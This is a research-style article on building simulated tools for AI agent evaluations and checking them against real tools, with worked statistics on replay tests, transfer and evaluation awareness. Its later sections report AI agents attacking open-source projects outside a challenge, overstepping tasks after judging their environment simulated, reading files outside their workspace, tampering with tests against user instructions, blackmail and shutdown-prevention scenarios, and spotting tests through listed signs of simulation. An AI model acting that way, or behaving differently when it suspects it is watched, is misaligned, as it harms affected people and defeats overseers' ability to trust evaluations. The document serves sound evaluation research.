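When model-run tools do return errors, the messages can be too vague or too helpful. In ParaAgent's simulator, the language model's prompt lists five broad error types, such as "PermissionError", and asks for a brief message. A real service might return the name of the missing permission, or a code that only its developers understand. Simia's lunch-break explanation is too helpful. The fix for both is to copy the real tool's messages word for word and let a program choose between them.

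A simulator whose tools never have faults would be unrealistic too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists faults found in production tools, including reporting success without changing anything and returning out-of-date information. A stale list of bookings is therefore a fault in the simulation only if the real booking system would have returned the new list.

### Who plays the tool, and which version

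Somerstep and colleagues used one model, Kimi-k2.5, to write the scenarios, act as the agent, simulate the tools and play the user. The agent got about 60% of the required tool calls right. This figure may be too high, because a model simulating a tool might accept the kinds of arguments it tends to produce as the agent, whereas a real service would apply its own rules. Khedar and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same model family as the agent, since it may favour its own habits, and the same caution seems sensible for the simulated tool. A simple precaution is to repeat some of the runs with a different model simulating the tools.

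Repeating runs can also show how much the scores depend on the version of the simulating model. Guo and colleagues tried two versions of GPT-4 Turbo with two settings for randomness. The average score of their best agent ranged from 73.2% to 77.3%, which they considered acceptable, but a difference of four points could easily reverse the order of two similar agents. They also warn that a company may change a model without changing its version number. Evaluators can avoid this problem by storing an open model and running it locally, which is one advantage of MirrorAPI and ToolEnv.

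### How these faults differ from a person's

People and language models both tend to accept commands that a real tool would reject. When a person does this, it mostly affects whether the command works. The researcher who played GPT-4's browser, for example, used a real browser, so a vague command still led to a real page. A language model that accepts the same command may also invent the page, and so change what is true in the simulated world.

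Human operators also make different errors from one another. One may be strict and another lenient, but random assignment spreads this variation across the agents. A language model with a fixed prompt may make the same mistake in every run, and running 1,000 more tests will then make the average more precise but no more accurate. Scripts have this problem too, but a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it, whereas a change to a prompt may fix one response and break another.

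Information is easier to withhold from a language model than from a human operator, who cannot forget the task after reading it. A program can send the simulating model only the command and the current state. Simia gives up some of this advantage by including the whole history of the run. Even with restricted information, a language model may be too helpful, as the model-run operator was in the study by Tang and colleagues.

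For most tools, it is probably best to combine a program with a language model. To simulate a mailbox, for example, an evaluator could keep the messages in a database and let a program check commands, move messages and return errors copied from the real service. A language model could write the initial messages, and a person could check them before the first run. During the run, the language model would only write replies from the people the agent emails. Its replies could still be too friendly or reveal too much, but the model could not lose a message or deliver one to an address that doesn't exist.

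## How to compare the simulated tool with the real one

A few plausible transcripts are weak evidence that a simulated tool is accurate, because a response can look right and still be wrong, and some differences never appear in a response. It is better to send the same commands to the simulated tool and the real one and compare the results, but the evaluator first has to decide which differences to look for. In the examples below, an agent has to reserve a study room on a library's website.

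### What to compare

The simulated browser should accept and reject the same commands as the real one. Wang and colleagues sent deliberately faulty calls to the live services they imitated in *MCP-Persona* to learn what real applications reject. The four kinds of fault they used all have equivalents on the library's booking form: a word where the form needs a number, a missing date, a booking for 400 people in a room for six, and an end time before the start time. The last is easy to overlook because each value is valid on its own. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which tests web agents in a browser, the software rejects and records any action with arguments of the wrong form instead of silently repairing it.

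The agent should also receive the same information it would from the real site, including anything that gets in its way. *WebForge* adds pop-ups and cookie notices to its generated sites because cleaner replicas leave them out. In *WAREX*, even the best of three agents clicked on a malicious pop-up 87% of the time. *WebHarbor* warns that replicas may also leak the answer or omit plausible alternatives. For example, the agent can't choose the wrong room if the simulated library lists only one.

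Once the agent has reserved a room, every page should show it as taken, even after the agent logs out and back in. But a simulated site may return the same confirmation page as the real one without saving the booking. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) therefore measures how closely a simulated screen resembles the real one, and separately measures whether the outcome was right for the underlying state.

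The simulated tool's errors should match the real tool's in kind, wording and frequency. The library's site might log people out after ten minutes, or time out on busy mornings. A short test will often miss rare errors. If 2% of page loads fail, there is a 36% chance that 50 loads will include no failures, so the evaluator needs counts from longer use of the real site.

Timing can change a score even when nothing else differs. A real site may reply "request received" and save the booking a moment later, whereas a simulated one usually saves it at once. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls to a small service that saved changes after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Of the 150 runs with a delay, they counted none as successful when they scored immediately and all 150 when they waited for the change to take effect. They chose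 the delays themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

Side effects are changes beyond the one the agent asked for, such as a confirmation email or an entry in a member's history. Some last after the run ends. In experiments by Casheekar and Tangirala, when two runs shared a service, the first changed the second's score in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when they reset the service between runs and checked the reset. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used.

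Finally, the same behaviour should get the same score with either tool. An evaluator can check a simulated site's database for a booking, but on the real site may have only a confirmation page and a language model's opinion of the transcript. The judge model in *AdvSim2Real* accepted 7.5–10.4% of the browser runs that failed a strict check, so part of any difference between the two scores may come from the scoring method. The evaluator also needs a rule for obstacles that exist only on the real site. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), some evaluations count CAPTCHAs and outages as failures by the agent, while others don't report them.

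### Observation, action, transition and reward

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu et al.) divides the differences between simulation and reality into differences in action, transition, observation and reward. These four parts come from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. In the earlier notation f(s, c) = (s′, o), action concerns the command c, transition concerns the new state s′, and observation concerns o. Reward is the value that the evaluator or user places on the result. The paper takes this division from research on robots and other learned controllers, where *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses it to sort methods for closing the gap.

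| Part | Examples for AI agents from Liu and colleagues | Criteria above |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, requests in other languages, badly transcribed speech | What the observation contains |
| Action | Several tools with the same name or similar functions | Which commands work |
| Transition | Time-outs, partial failures, incomplete responses | State, errors, side effects, most timing |
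| Reward | Delays and costs that a simple accuracy score ignores | Scoring |

The division helps evaluators notice when a whole category is missing. For example, an evaluator who has matched every page may have forgotten that users of the deployed agent pay for each call. The division is less useful as a checklist because the transition category covers so much.

These categories can also overlap. Liu and colleagues describe agents that understand a request in Chinese and choose the right tool, but fill in Chinese values where the tool requires English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues call this an observation gap because the request differs from those in most benchmarks. But if a simulated tool accepted the Chinese values, the agent would appear to succeed, and the fault would be in which commands the tool accepts.

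*AgentRobustBench* tried to measure which parts of a tool environment matter most by altering one part at a time in 199 short tasks and testing 21 models. Changes to observations, such as typing errors, lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Confusing duplicate tools usually lowered it by 10–20 points, temporary tool failures by about 30, and misleading names or descriptions of a tool's speed and cost by about 40.

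This suggests that evaluators should worry more about errors the simulation leaves out than about slightly different wording, but the figures are easy to misread. The benchmark made the first tool call fail in every transition test. If such an error occurred in 5% of real tasks, a 30-point drop would lower the overall score by about 1.5 points. The "reward" changes altered the information agents used to choose a tool, not how the evaluator scored them. Most of the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and today's leading models may recover from errors more often.

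### The replay test

The replay test compares the two tools one call at a time.

1. The evaluator uses the real tool through a test account and records each call, the response and the state beforehand.
2. They restore that state in the simulated tool.
3. They send it the same call.
4. They compare the two responses and, if possible, the two states afterwards.

The second step is easy to neglect. If the recorded call reserves room 3 and the simulated library has no room 3, the call will fail even if the simulation's booking rules are correct.

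The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as a match. Requiring identical text is usually too strict. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that the order of the fields in a tool call may be irrelevant, whereas a different account number usually matters. It also helps to send some calls to the real tool twice, to see how much its own responses vary. The tools in *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included weather tools whose answers changed over time and fortune-telling tools that gave a random answer on every call. If a real tool reproduces its earlier response only 90% of the time, a 90% match from the simulated tool may be as good as the evaluator can expect.

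Rating how plausible simulated responses look can't replace comparing them with real ones. When Guo and colleagues tested simulated responses to successful calls, their judge gave the general model o1-preview 7.67 out of 10 and their specialised MirrorAPI 6.86. But MirrorAPI's responses were closer to the real ones, scoring 35.6 against 19.2 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. The judge had checked the responses against the documentation and the request, not against what the real service returned. *WebWorld* (2026) uses separate scores for whether a simulated page correctly reflects the agent's action and how real it looks beside the actual page.

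The recorded calls also have to resemble the calls that agents will make. *Firefly* replaces live services with a store of recorded responses and a language model that handles calls not in the store. Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the responses delivered to agents were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. But this figure excludes the 34.7% of calls for which the simulator returned an error because nothing similar was on record. Only about 52% of all calls received a real recorded response, and the live services would probably have answered many of the calls that returned errors.

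Lu and colleagues argue that most of the refused calls were wrong anyway. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed greatly from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. This is weak evidence, because a refusal can also cause a run to fail. An evaluator could check the claim by sending a sample of the refused calls to the real services.

### A replay test of 14 office tools

Wang and colleagues ran a replay test on all 14 of their simulated tools for Lark, an office application with chats and calendars. They used 50 real interaction traces, half of which had ended in failure, and rebuilt the starting state for each. They compared two versions of the tools. A language model had written the code for the first version from recorded calls, including the deliberately faulty ones. The second version relied on the documentation alone.

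| Basis of the simulated tools | Successes reproduced (of 25) | Failures reproduced (of 25) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | 23 | 24 | 94% |
| Documentation only | 12 | 17 | 58% |

The documentation-only version accepted eight calls that the real tools had refused and refused 13 that they had accepted, often because it had invented restrictions. An evaluator who checked only for wrongly accepted calls would have missed the more common error. The documentation-only version also gave generic error messages, whereas the other version reproduced Lark's specific error codes and formats.

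The equal split between successes and failures is worth copying. If only 5% of the test calls had failed, a simulated tool that accepted every call would have scored 95%, whereas with this split it would score 50%.

The 94% figure is rough because it comes from only 50 traces, fewer than four per tool, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. It also measures only whether both versions succeeded or both failed. Two successful responses could list different meetings and still count as agreement, although Wang and colleagues found that the texts were fairly similar. The test covered one of the benchmark's 12 personal applications, so agreement could be higher or lower for the others.

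### How well language models predict state changes

*EnvSimBench* is a stricter test because it compares the resulting states as well as the responses. Liu, Hui and colleagues took 400 tool calls from 167 small programs that imitate systems such as a fund manager's records or a login service. Seven models were given the current state and the tool's code, and had to predict the response to each call and list every change to the state. Running the code provided the correct answers.

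Overall, the models got the new state entirely right for 32.5–42.3% of the calls, and most of these successes were calls that changed nothing.

| Values changed by the call | Range of the seven models' accuracy on the new state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

Accuracy rises slightly in the last row because some large changes are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. A larger set of 1,300 calls showed a similar pattern, with accuracy of 53–81% at one change and 1–6% at five. Turning on the models' reasoning mode barely helped.

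A correct response often came with a wrong state. When a call changed five values, the model GLM-5 gave exactly the right response 90% of the time and the right state 2% of the time. It would have scored highly on a replay test that compared only responses. In the library example, the agent would read that it had reserved the room, but the simulated calendar might still show the room as free.

Some of these failures are harmless. One call checks a one-time passcode and changes five values, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five changes, but its time was off by 34 seconds, so its answer counted as wrong. No model can work out the exact time from the code, and values of this kind appear in about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Other failures are serious. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed",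 although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

These results support keeping the state in a database. They are weaker evidence of how well a language model would imitate a real website, because the reference systems were artificial and the models received the code, which evaluators of a commercial site rarely have. Newer models may also do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

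### From single calls to whole runs

Both of these tests restore the correct state before each item, so an error in one can't affect the next. Replaying a whole session in order lets errors carry over. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trace2Eval* with recorded sessions of coding agents. They rebuilt the user's files and software from the recording, repeated the original commands in order, and had a language model score each result from 0 to 1 for agreement with the recorded one. They used low scores to find and repair missing files or programs, then replayed the session. The average score was 0.9175. This average could result from small differences in every result or from completely wrong results in about 8% of them.

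Like disagreements between operators, rare mismatches add up over a long run. Suppose 98% of a simulated tool's responses match the real tool's, and mismatches are independent of each other. The chance that a run of 30 calls contains no mismatch is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so almost half of the runs contain at least one. For 95% of runs to match throughout, about 99.8% of the individual responses would have to match.

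Mismatches are rarely independent, though. At a rate of 2%, a 30-call run contains 0.6 mismatches on average. If no run contains more than one, 40% of runs match throughout. That share could rise to as much as 98% if the mismatches all occur in a few runs, for example because one part of the site is badly simulated. In an especially bad case, every mismatch falls on the command that confirms the booking, which the agent uses once per run and which decides the score. The simulated tool would then get that command wrong in 60% of runs while still matching the real one on 98% of calls.

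The 55% figure also depends on the assumption that every mismatch matters. A mismatch affects the result only if it changes what the agent does or how the evaluator scores the run. A slightly different heading on the library's home page will probably do neither. If only one mismatch in ten matters, the chance of a run without a harmful mismatch rises to 0.998³⁰, or about 94%.

A count of mismatches can greatly understate the damage from a single harmful one. If the simulated site fails to save a booking, the agent may try to make it again, and every later page may then differ from what the real site would have shown. The agent may also issue commands that nobody recorded, so the replay test never checked them.

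An evaluator can test whether a particular mismatch affects the agent's next step by giving the agent two versions of the same history, one ending with the real response and the other with the simulated one. The agent's choices vary even when its input is the same, so each version needs perhaps 20 repetitions. If the agent reserves room 3 in 18 of 20 repetitions with one response and 17 of 20 with the other, the mismatch probably doesn't affect that step. If the numbers are 18 and 4, it clearly does. This test can miss later effects, such as the agent using a wrong closing time ten steps afterwards, and finding those requires running whole tasks with both tools.

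There will usually be too many mismatches to test them all this way, so the evaluator needs to rank them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a simulated screen a low rating if the main visible effect of the latest action is wrong or missing, even when most of the background matches. This is a sensible rule, and for the library site it would put a missing booking confirmation at the top and a misplaced menu near the bottom. The rule covers only what is visible, so the evaluator should rank errors in the stored state separately, starting with the values that determine the score.

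## How to check whether the agent notices the simulation

A simulated mailbox can pass every replay test and still look fake. A mailbox with only six emails, all about the test scenario, resembles hardly any working mailbox, even if the tool returns each email correctly. An agent that notices the mailbox is simulated may behave differently than it would with a real one. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model mentions it.

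### How noticing distorts a result

Suppose an agent suspects that its tool is simulated in a share q of runs. It deletes files without permission at a rate p₁ when it suspects this and at a rate p₀ when it takes the tool for real. The evaluator measures

q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

If the deployed agent never doubts its tools, its true rate is p₀, and the measured rate is off by q(p₁ − p₀). With q = 0.5 and p₀ = 10%, an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test (p₁ = 2%) gets a measured rate of 6%, which is too low. An agent that deletes more freely because it thinks nothing real is at stake (p₁ = 30%) gets 20%, which is too high.

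The formula also applies to success rates in a capability evaluation, but p₁ and p₀ are usually closer there, because an agent trying to finish the task has the same skill whether or not it believes the tool is real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) names two exceptions: a model may deliberately underperform, or it may cheat by using its knowledge that the task is a test. In a propensity evaluation, the agent's choice may depend on whether it thinks its actions could hurt anyone, so noticing the simulation can change the behavior the evaluator wants to measure.

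OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges. Language models simulated all the tools, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as attacking open-source projects. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the 12% rate would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real ones.

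Agents can also doubt that real tools are real. The Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models overstepped their task after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. If a deployed agent has such doubts in a share r of its runs, the error in the formula becomes (q − r)(p₁ − p₀), and the rate p₁ also matters for deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than the earlier Mythos 5 to take harmful actions once convinced that it was in a simulation.

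### Signs in the tool's output

| Sign | Example | What could reveal it to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names and addresses | An email from John Doe of Acme Corporation | One response |
| Overly convenient files | A folder that contains only a list of passwords | One response |
| Missing clutter | An inbox without newsletters or old threads | One long response |
| Contradictory state | A deleted file that is back in the next listing | Two responses |
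| A language model's style | Five customers who all write the same tidy paragraphs | Several responses |
| A helpful person's style | An error message that suggests what to try next | One response and some knowledge of the real tool |
| Delay | A page that takes 20 seconds to arrive | A timestamp or a clock the agent can read |

A person would first notice the delay in a simulated tool's responses, but a model usually can't detect it without a clock. An agent with a shell can check the time before and after a command. It can also look for evidence that wouldn't appear in any tool response, such as the simulator's own files.

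*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. In early experiments, agents inferred that they were in a simulation. The sensors' timestamps counted up from zero, and some sensors had placeholder names. One agent identified the simulation program, BioSim, from its sensor names and the way it reported data. Another read implementation files outside its workspace. The researchers introduced calendar dates and realistic equipment names, and made each tool call move the clock forward slightly.

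When a language model simulates the tools, it may introduce signs that the environment is fake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that the basic version of the auditing tool Petri could give the agent suspiciously convenient tools and return results that seemed obviously fake. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's simulating model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. They then read the reasoning of a judge model that had correctly identified the simulated runs. With the real material, the judge cited a run being "too clean" much less often, but cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think this is because a more complicated environment is harder for the simulating model to keep track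 of. Storing the files in a program would avoid this trade-off.

### Is it the tool or the task?

An agent may suspect a test because of the task it is given, however realistic the tools are. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between awareness that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the environment, which includes the tools and the simulated user. Improving the tools can reduce only the second kind.

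Souly and colleagues used ordinary tasks to measure how much the simulated environment itself helps models recognise an evaluation. They logged their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise each session as a task. They reran the tasks with simulated tools modelled closely on Claude Code's, then asked models which transcript in each pair came from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Every model was better at identifying the evaluation when the same simulated tools were used in scenarios that gave the agent a chance to sabotage safety research. The models' explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

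The 62% may understate how noticeable the simulated tools were. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. Li and colleagues later found that the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in such judgements, and that every judge they tested rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Souly and colleagues' best judge was a preview of Opus 4.5, so its simulated sessions may have looked real partly because of how it writes.

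Newer models seem harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulated sessions from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each with its original. They tried running the agent inside the real Claude Code program and having a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated response before the agent received it. With either improvement alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 correctly identified the real session in over 80% of pairs. The two studies used different simulators and different sessions, so the models' progress may explain only part of the difference.

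Sometimes the task is so unusual that better simulated tools barely help. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which an agent could prevent its own shutdown. A judge almost never mistook the simulation for real use, even when the simulating model had real material to copy. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and also giving the model the real material raised it only to 19.3%.

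### Asking the model afterwards

The simplest check is to give a model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, the benchmark asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluation or deployment. The best result was an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

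*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with newer material, testing 12 models on 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. These figures show that models can often recognise tests, but not how much the tools contribute to that recognition, because the real and test transcripts also contain different tasks.

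Whether a model says a transcript is a test can depend heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked about their origin. Asking may also make the model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't. Evaluators can partly control for this by asking the same question about real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues found false alarms of this kind, with Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelling some real Claude Code sessions as evaluations.

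A model that recognises a test when asked may not have considered during the run that it was being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat recognition when asked as an upper limit on awareness, provided that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that doesn't recognise the test from a transcript may still have noticed it during the run, because an agent with a shell may have seen signs that the transcript leaves out, such as files the evaluator did not log.

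### Reading the reasoning

Evaluators can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests or simulated tools. This captures suspicion as it arises and avoids asking the agent a leading question. According to OpenAI, the evaluation company Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

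An agent may raise the possibility of simulation without having a settled belief about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) examined models that reached simulated internet services, such as a copy of GitHub. Most of the models considered whether the services were simulated, and did so in a majority of their runs. But they often treated the services as real in one part of a run and as simulated in another. Every model except Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. It therefore makes sense to record both whether the agent ever raises the question and what it seems to believe just before the action that decides the score.

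The greatest weakness of this check is that an agent can notice the simulation without mentioning it. If 100 runs contain no remark about a test, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the agent makes such remarks in fewer than about 3% of runs, but the agent may still notice the simulation in all of them. After the corrections to the habitat simulation, the researchers analysed 672 episodes. Only three of the agents' reports used the word "simulation" or a close variant, and the agent did not claim to be in one in any of the three. The researchers conclude that the corrections changed what agents wrote but cannot guarantee that an agent believes the habitat is real.

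In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned being tested, but when they asked it to compare audits with real conversations, it judged the real one more realistic about 99% of the time. Some of this gap arose because the real conversations were ordinary chats, so the topic alone could give an audit away, and because GPT-5.5's reasoning was not always readable.

Anthropic's system cards have become more cautious about treating a model's silence as evidence that it hasn't noticed a test. In October 2025, the company withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had clearly recognised tests in all three, and Anthropic expected that it was also aware of being tested when it did not say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). The card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported fewer remarks about tests than for its predecessor,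 but further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

Developers can also check whether the model's internal representations distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that they largely appeared to, although this awareness had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly. Outside evaluators can't run this check on a closed model, and a model may represent the difference without acting on it.

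Evaluators can also make stated awareness a less reliable measure by selecting for conversations without it. Petri's simulating model can rewind a conversation and try again when the agent voices suspicion. Souly and colleagues point out that the final conversation then contains fewer such remarks, and that the simulating model may simply have found a version in which it can't detect the awareness. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more detailed scenarios and a filter that prompts the simulating model to rewrite unrealistic responses. Together, these changes reduced stated awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The developers had used stated awareness to guide their adjustments to the scenarios, and they acknowledge having no concrete evidence of how much unstated awareness fell.

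### Comparing simulated and real transcripts

A third check gives a judge model one simulated and one real transcript and asks which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated one, and 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. Kissane and colleagues ran 50 simulated coding audits and found that using real prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, still picked correctly about two times in three.

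The win rate depends on the judge as much as on the simulation. With the basic version of Petri, Ahlqvist and colleagues measured 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7, with each model judging audits of itself. Haiku preferred the simulated transcripts to the real ones, so it was evidently relying on something other than authenticity. A high win rate with a weak judge is little evidence that a stronger agent would fail to notice the simulation.

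The choice of real transcripts also affects the comparison. Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other and found that Sonnet 4.5 considered the harmful ones less realistic. If the real examples are all harmless, a judge can pick out a simulated run by its subject and ignore the tools. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses 30 real comparison sessions, ten of which contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour doesn't mark a session as simulated. Because its audits continue real sessions, it also measures the win rate of each original session. If the original wins 45% of comparisons and the simulated continuation wins 30%, the simulation has probably made the session less realistic, even if 30% would be a good result elsewhere.

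OpenAI also builds tests from real sessions. Its *Deployment Simulation* describes the basic method, which is to take a recent conversation, remove the model's original response and let a new model answer instead. The conversation up to that point is real, so it contains few signs of a test. If the new model calls a tool, however, the result usually has to be simulated, because the original files and services have changed.

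OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A language model wrote the tool responses and could run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace. A judge mistook the simulated continuation for the original in 42.6% of pairs, which is close to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions.

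OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative, because several different models produced the original sessions. The gap between 9.6% and 0.76% therefore mixes the effect of the simulated tools with the effect of a different model. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may notice things that Sol misses. It would help to have Astra judge the pairs itself, and to measure how often it makes such remarks in real sessions after release.

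### Testing whether behaviour changes

Even if an agent notices the simulation, the result may still hold. The most direct check is to make the tools more realistic and see whether the agent behaves differently. Kissane and colleagues measured how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with a software test that it could not pass honestly, after the user had told it not to. Making the audits more realistic made no significant difference. With the older Sonnet 3.7, tampering rose slightly, but the margin of error was large. They also warn that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being evaluated. If so, improving realism from 4.6% to 32.8% could have no effect on behaviour, while a further improvement could still change it.

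Making a scenario more realistic can also change the situation the agent faces, so a change in behaviour may not come from awareness of the simulation. In *Petri 2.0*, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in the more realistic scenarios. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's developers concluded that some models had likely missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which now came later and were surrounded by mundane content. Ahlqvist and colleagues found the opposite with Sonnet 4.6, which went along with harmful requests more often when they were part of routine work. The model had refused in the basic audits, where the harm was stated openly.

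To isolate the effect of the tools' realism, an evaluator should change only the signs of simulation and keep the task, the prompt and the opportunity to misbehave the same. In a simulated mailbox, the evaluator could replace the placeholder names and correct the timestamps, but leave the tempting email's wording and position unchanged. Adding 200 ordinary emails is also worthwhile, but it needs a separate comparison that counts only the runs in which the agent opened the tempting email.

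OpenAI tried a simpler alternative with the Astra data, excluding every task on which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned a test. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer after the exclusions. Stated awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's advantage. But the comparison can't rule out an effect of unstated awareness, and the excluded tasks may have been unusual in other ways, since strange or risky situations are most likely to make a model suspicious.

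An evaluator can also get a rough estimate of p₁ by telling the agent in some runs that the tools are simulated. If the agent behaves the same as in the ordinary runs, noticing probably has little effect on the result. If it behaves differently, the difference is harder to interpret, because the agent may take the announcement as permission or not believe it.

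## How to test whether results carry over to the deployed tool

The most direct way to find out whether a result transfers is to run the same agent on the same tasks with both the simulated tool and the real one. A replay test compares only single responses, but this test also covers what the agent does with them, including whether it recovers from errors. Evaluators often can't run it because the real tool doesn't exist or isn't safe to use, but they can still run partial tests.

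### The same tasks with both tools

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with each tool.

| | Succeeds with the real tool | Fails with the real tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the simulated tool | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Fails with the simulated tool | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The success rates are 58% and 46%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The exact McNemar test can check whether this gap could be due to chance. It uses only the 24 tasks with different results, because the other 76 don't show which tool is easier. If the tools were equally easy, each of the 24 tasks would be as likely to succeed with one tool as with the other, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time.

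The standard error of the gap is

√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.0475

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 21 points. The simulated tool is probably easier, but the difference could be small or very large. If the proportions stayed the same, narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 350 tasks.

Using the same tasks with both tools makes the estimated difference in success rates much more precise. If the evaluator had given the agent 100 tasks with one tool and 100 different tasks with the other, the same success rates would have produced an interval from about −2 to 26 points. Repeating a few tasks many times is no substitute for using many different tasks, since running each of ten tasks ten times reveals little about other tasks.

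Agents vary from run to run, so the simulated tool may not be responsible for every task that came out differently. The evaluator should therefore run the agent twice with the real tool as well. If those two runs disagree on 20 tasks, ordinary variation could account for most of the 24 disagreements between the simulated and real tools. The gap would still be evidence, because ordinary variation should produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other.

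Runs on the simulated and deployed tools need the same prompt, scaffold, model version and limits. Kadian and colleagues compared navigation models in a simulator and on a robot, using identical starting points and goals, and could switch between the two by changing one line of code. On the web, the evaluator should also alternate between the simulated and deployed tools instead of completing all the runs on one first. *Emergence WebVoyager* warns that location, time of day and temporary changes on a site's servers can affect a live run.

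Someone then has to read the 18 transcripts in which only the simulated tool led to success. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both. Some failures have even less to do with the agent. In *WebFovea* (2026), which tested a web agent on 100 public tasks, the researchers could not reach 16 sites from their network, and 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition.

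As a control, a person can try the same tasks with the real tool at about the same time as the agent. Zhang and colleagues had people complete every task in *ClawBench* in the same recording environment that the agents used. If both the person and the agent fail a task, the problem is probably with the site. If only the agent fails, because the site detected a bot, the evaluator should count the failure, since a deployed agent would meet the same obstacle.

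### Rankings and levels

A test with one agent measures the gap between simulated and deployed results for that agent. The evaluator has to test several agents to find out whether they rank in the same order on both tools.

| Agent | Simulated tool | Real tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 52% | 18 |
| B | 62% | 55% | 7 |
| C | 58% | 46% | 12 |
| D | 41% | 33% | 8 |
| E | 30% | 28% | 2 |

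The order is the same except that A and B change places. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number between −1 and 1:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, which is 1 for A and B and 0 for the others.

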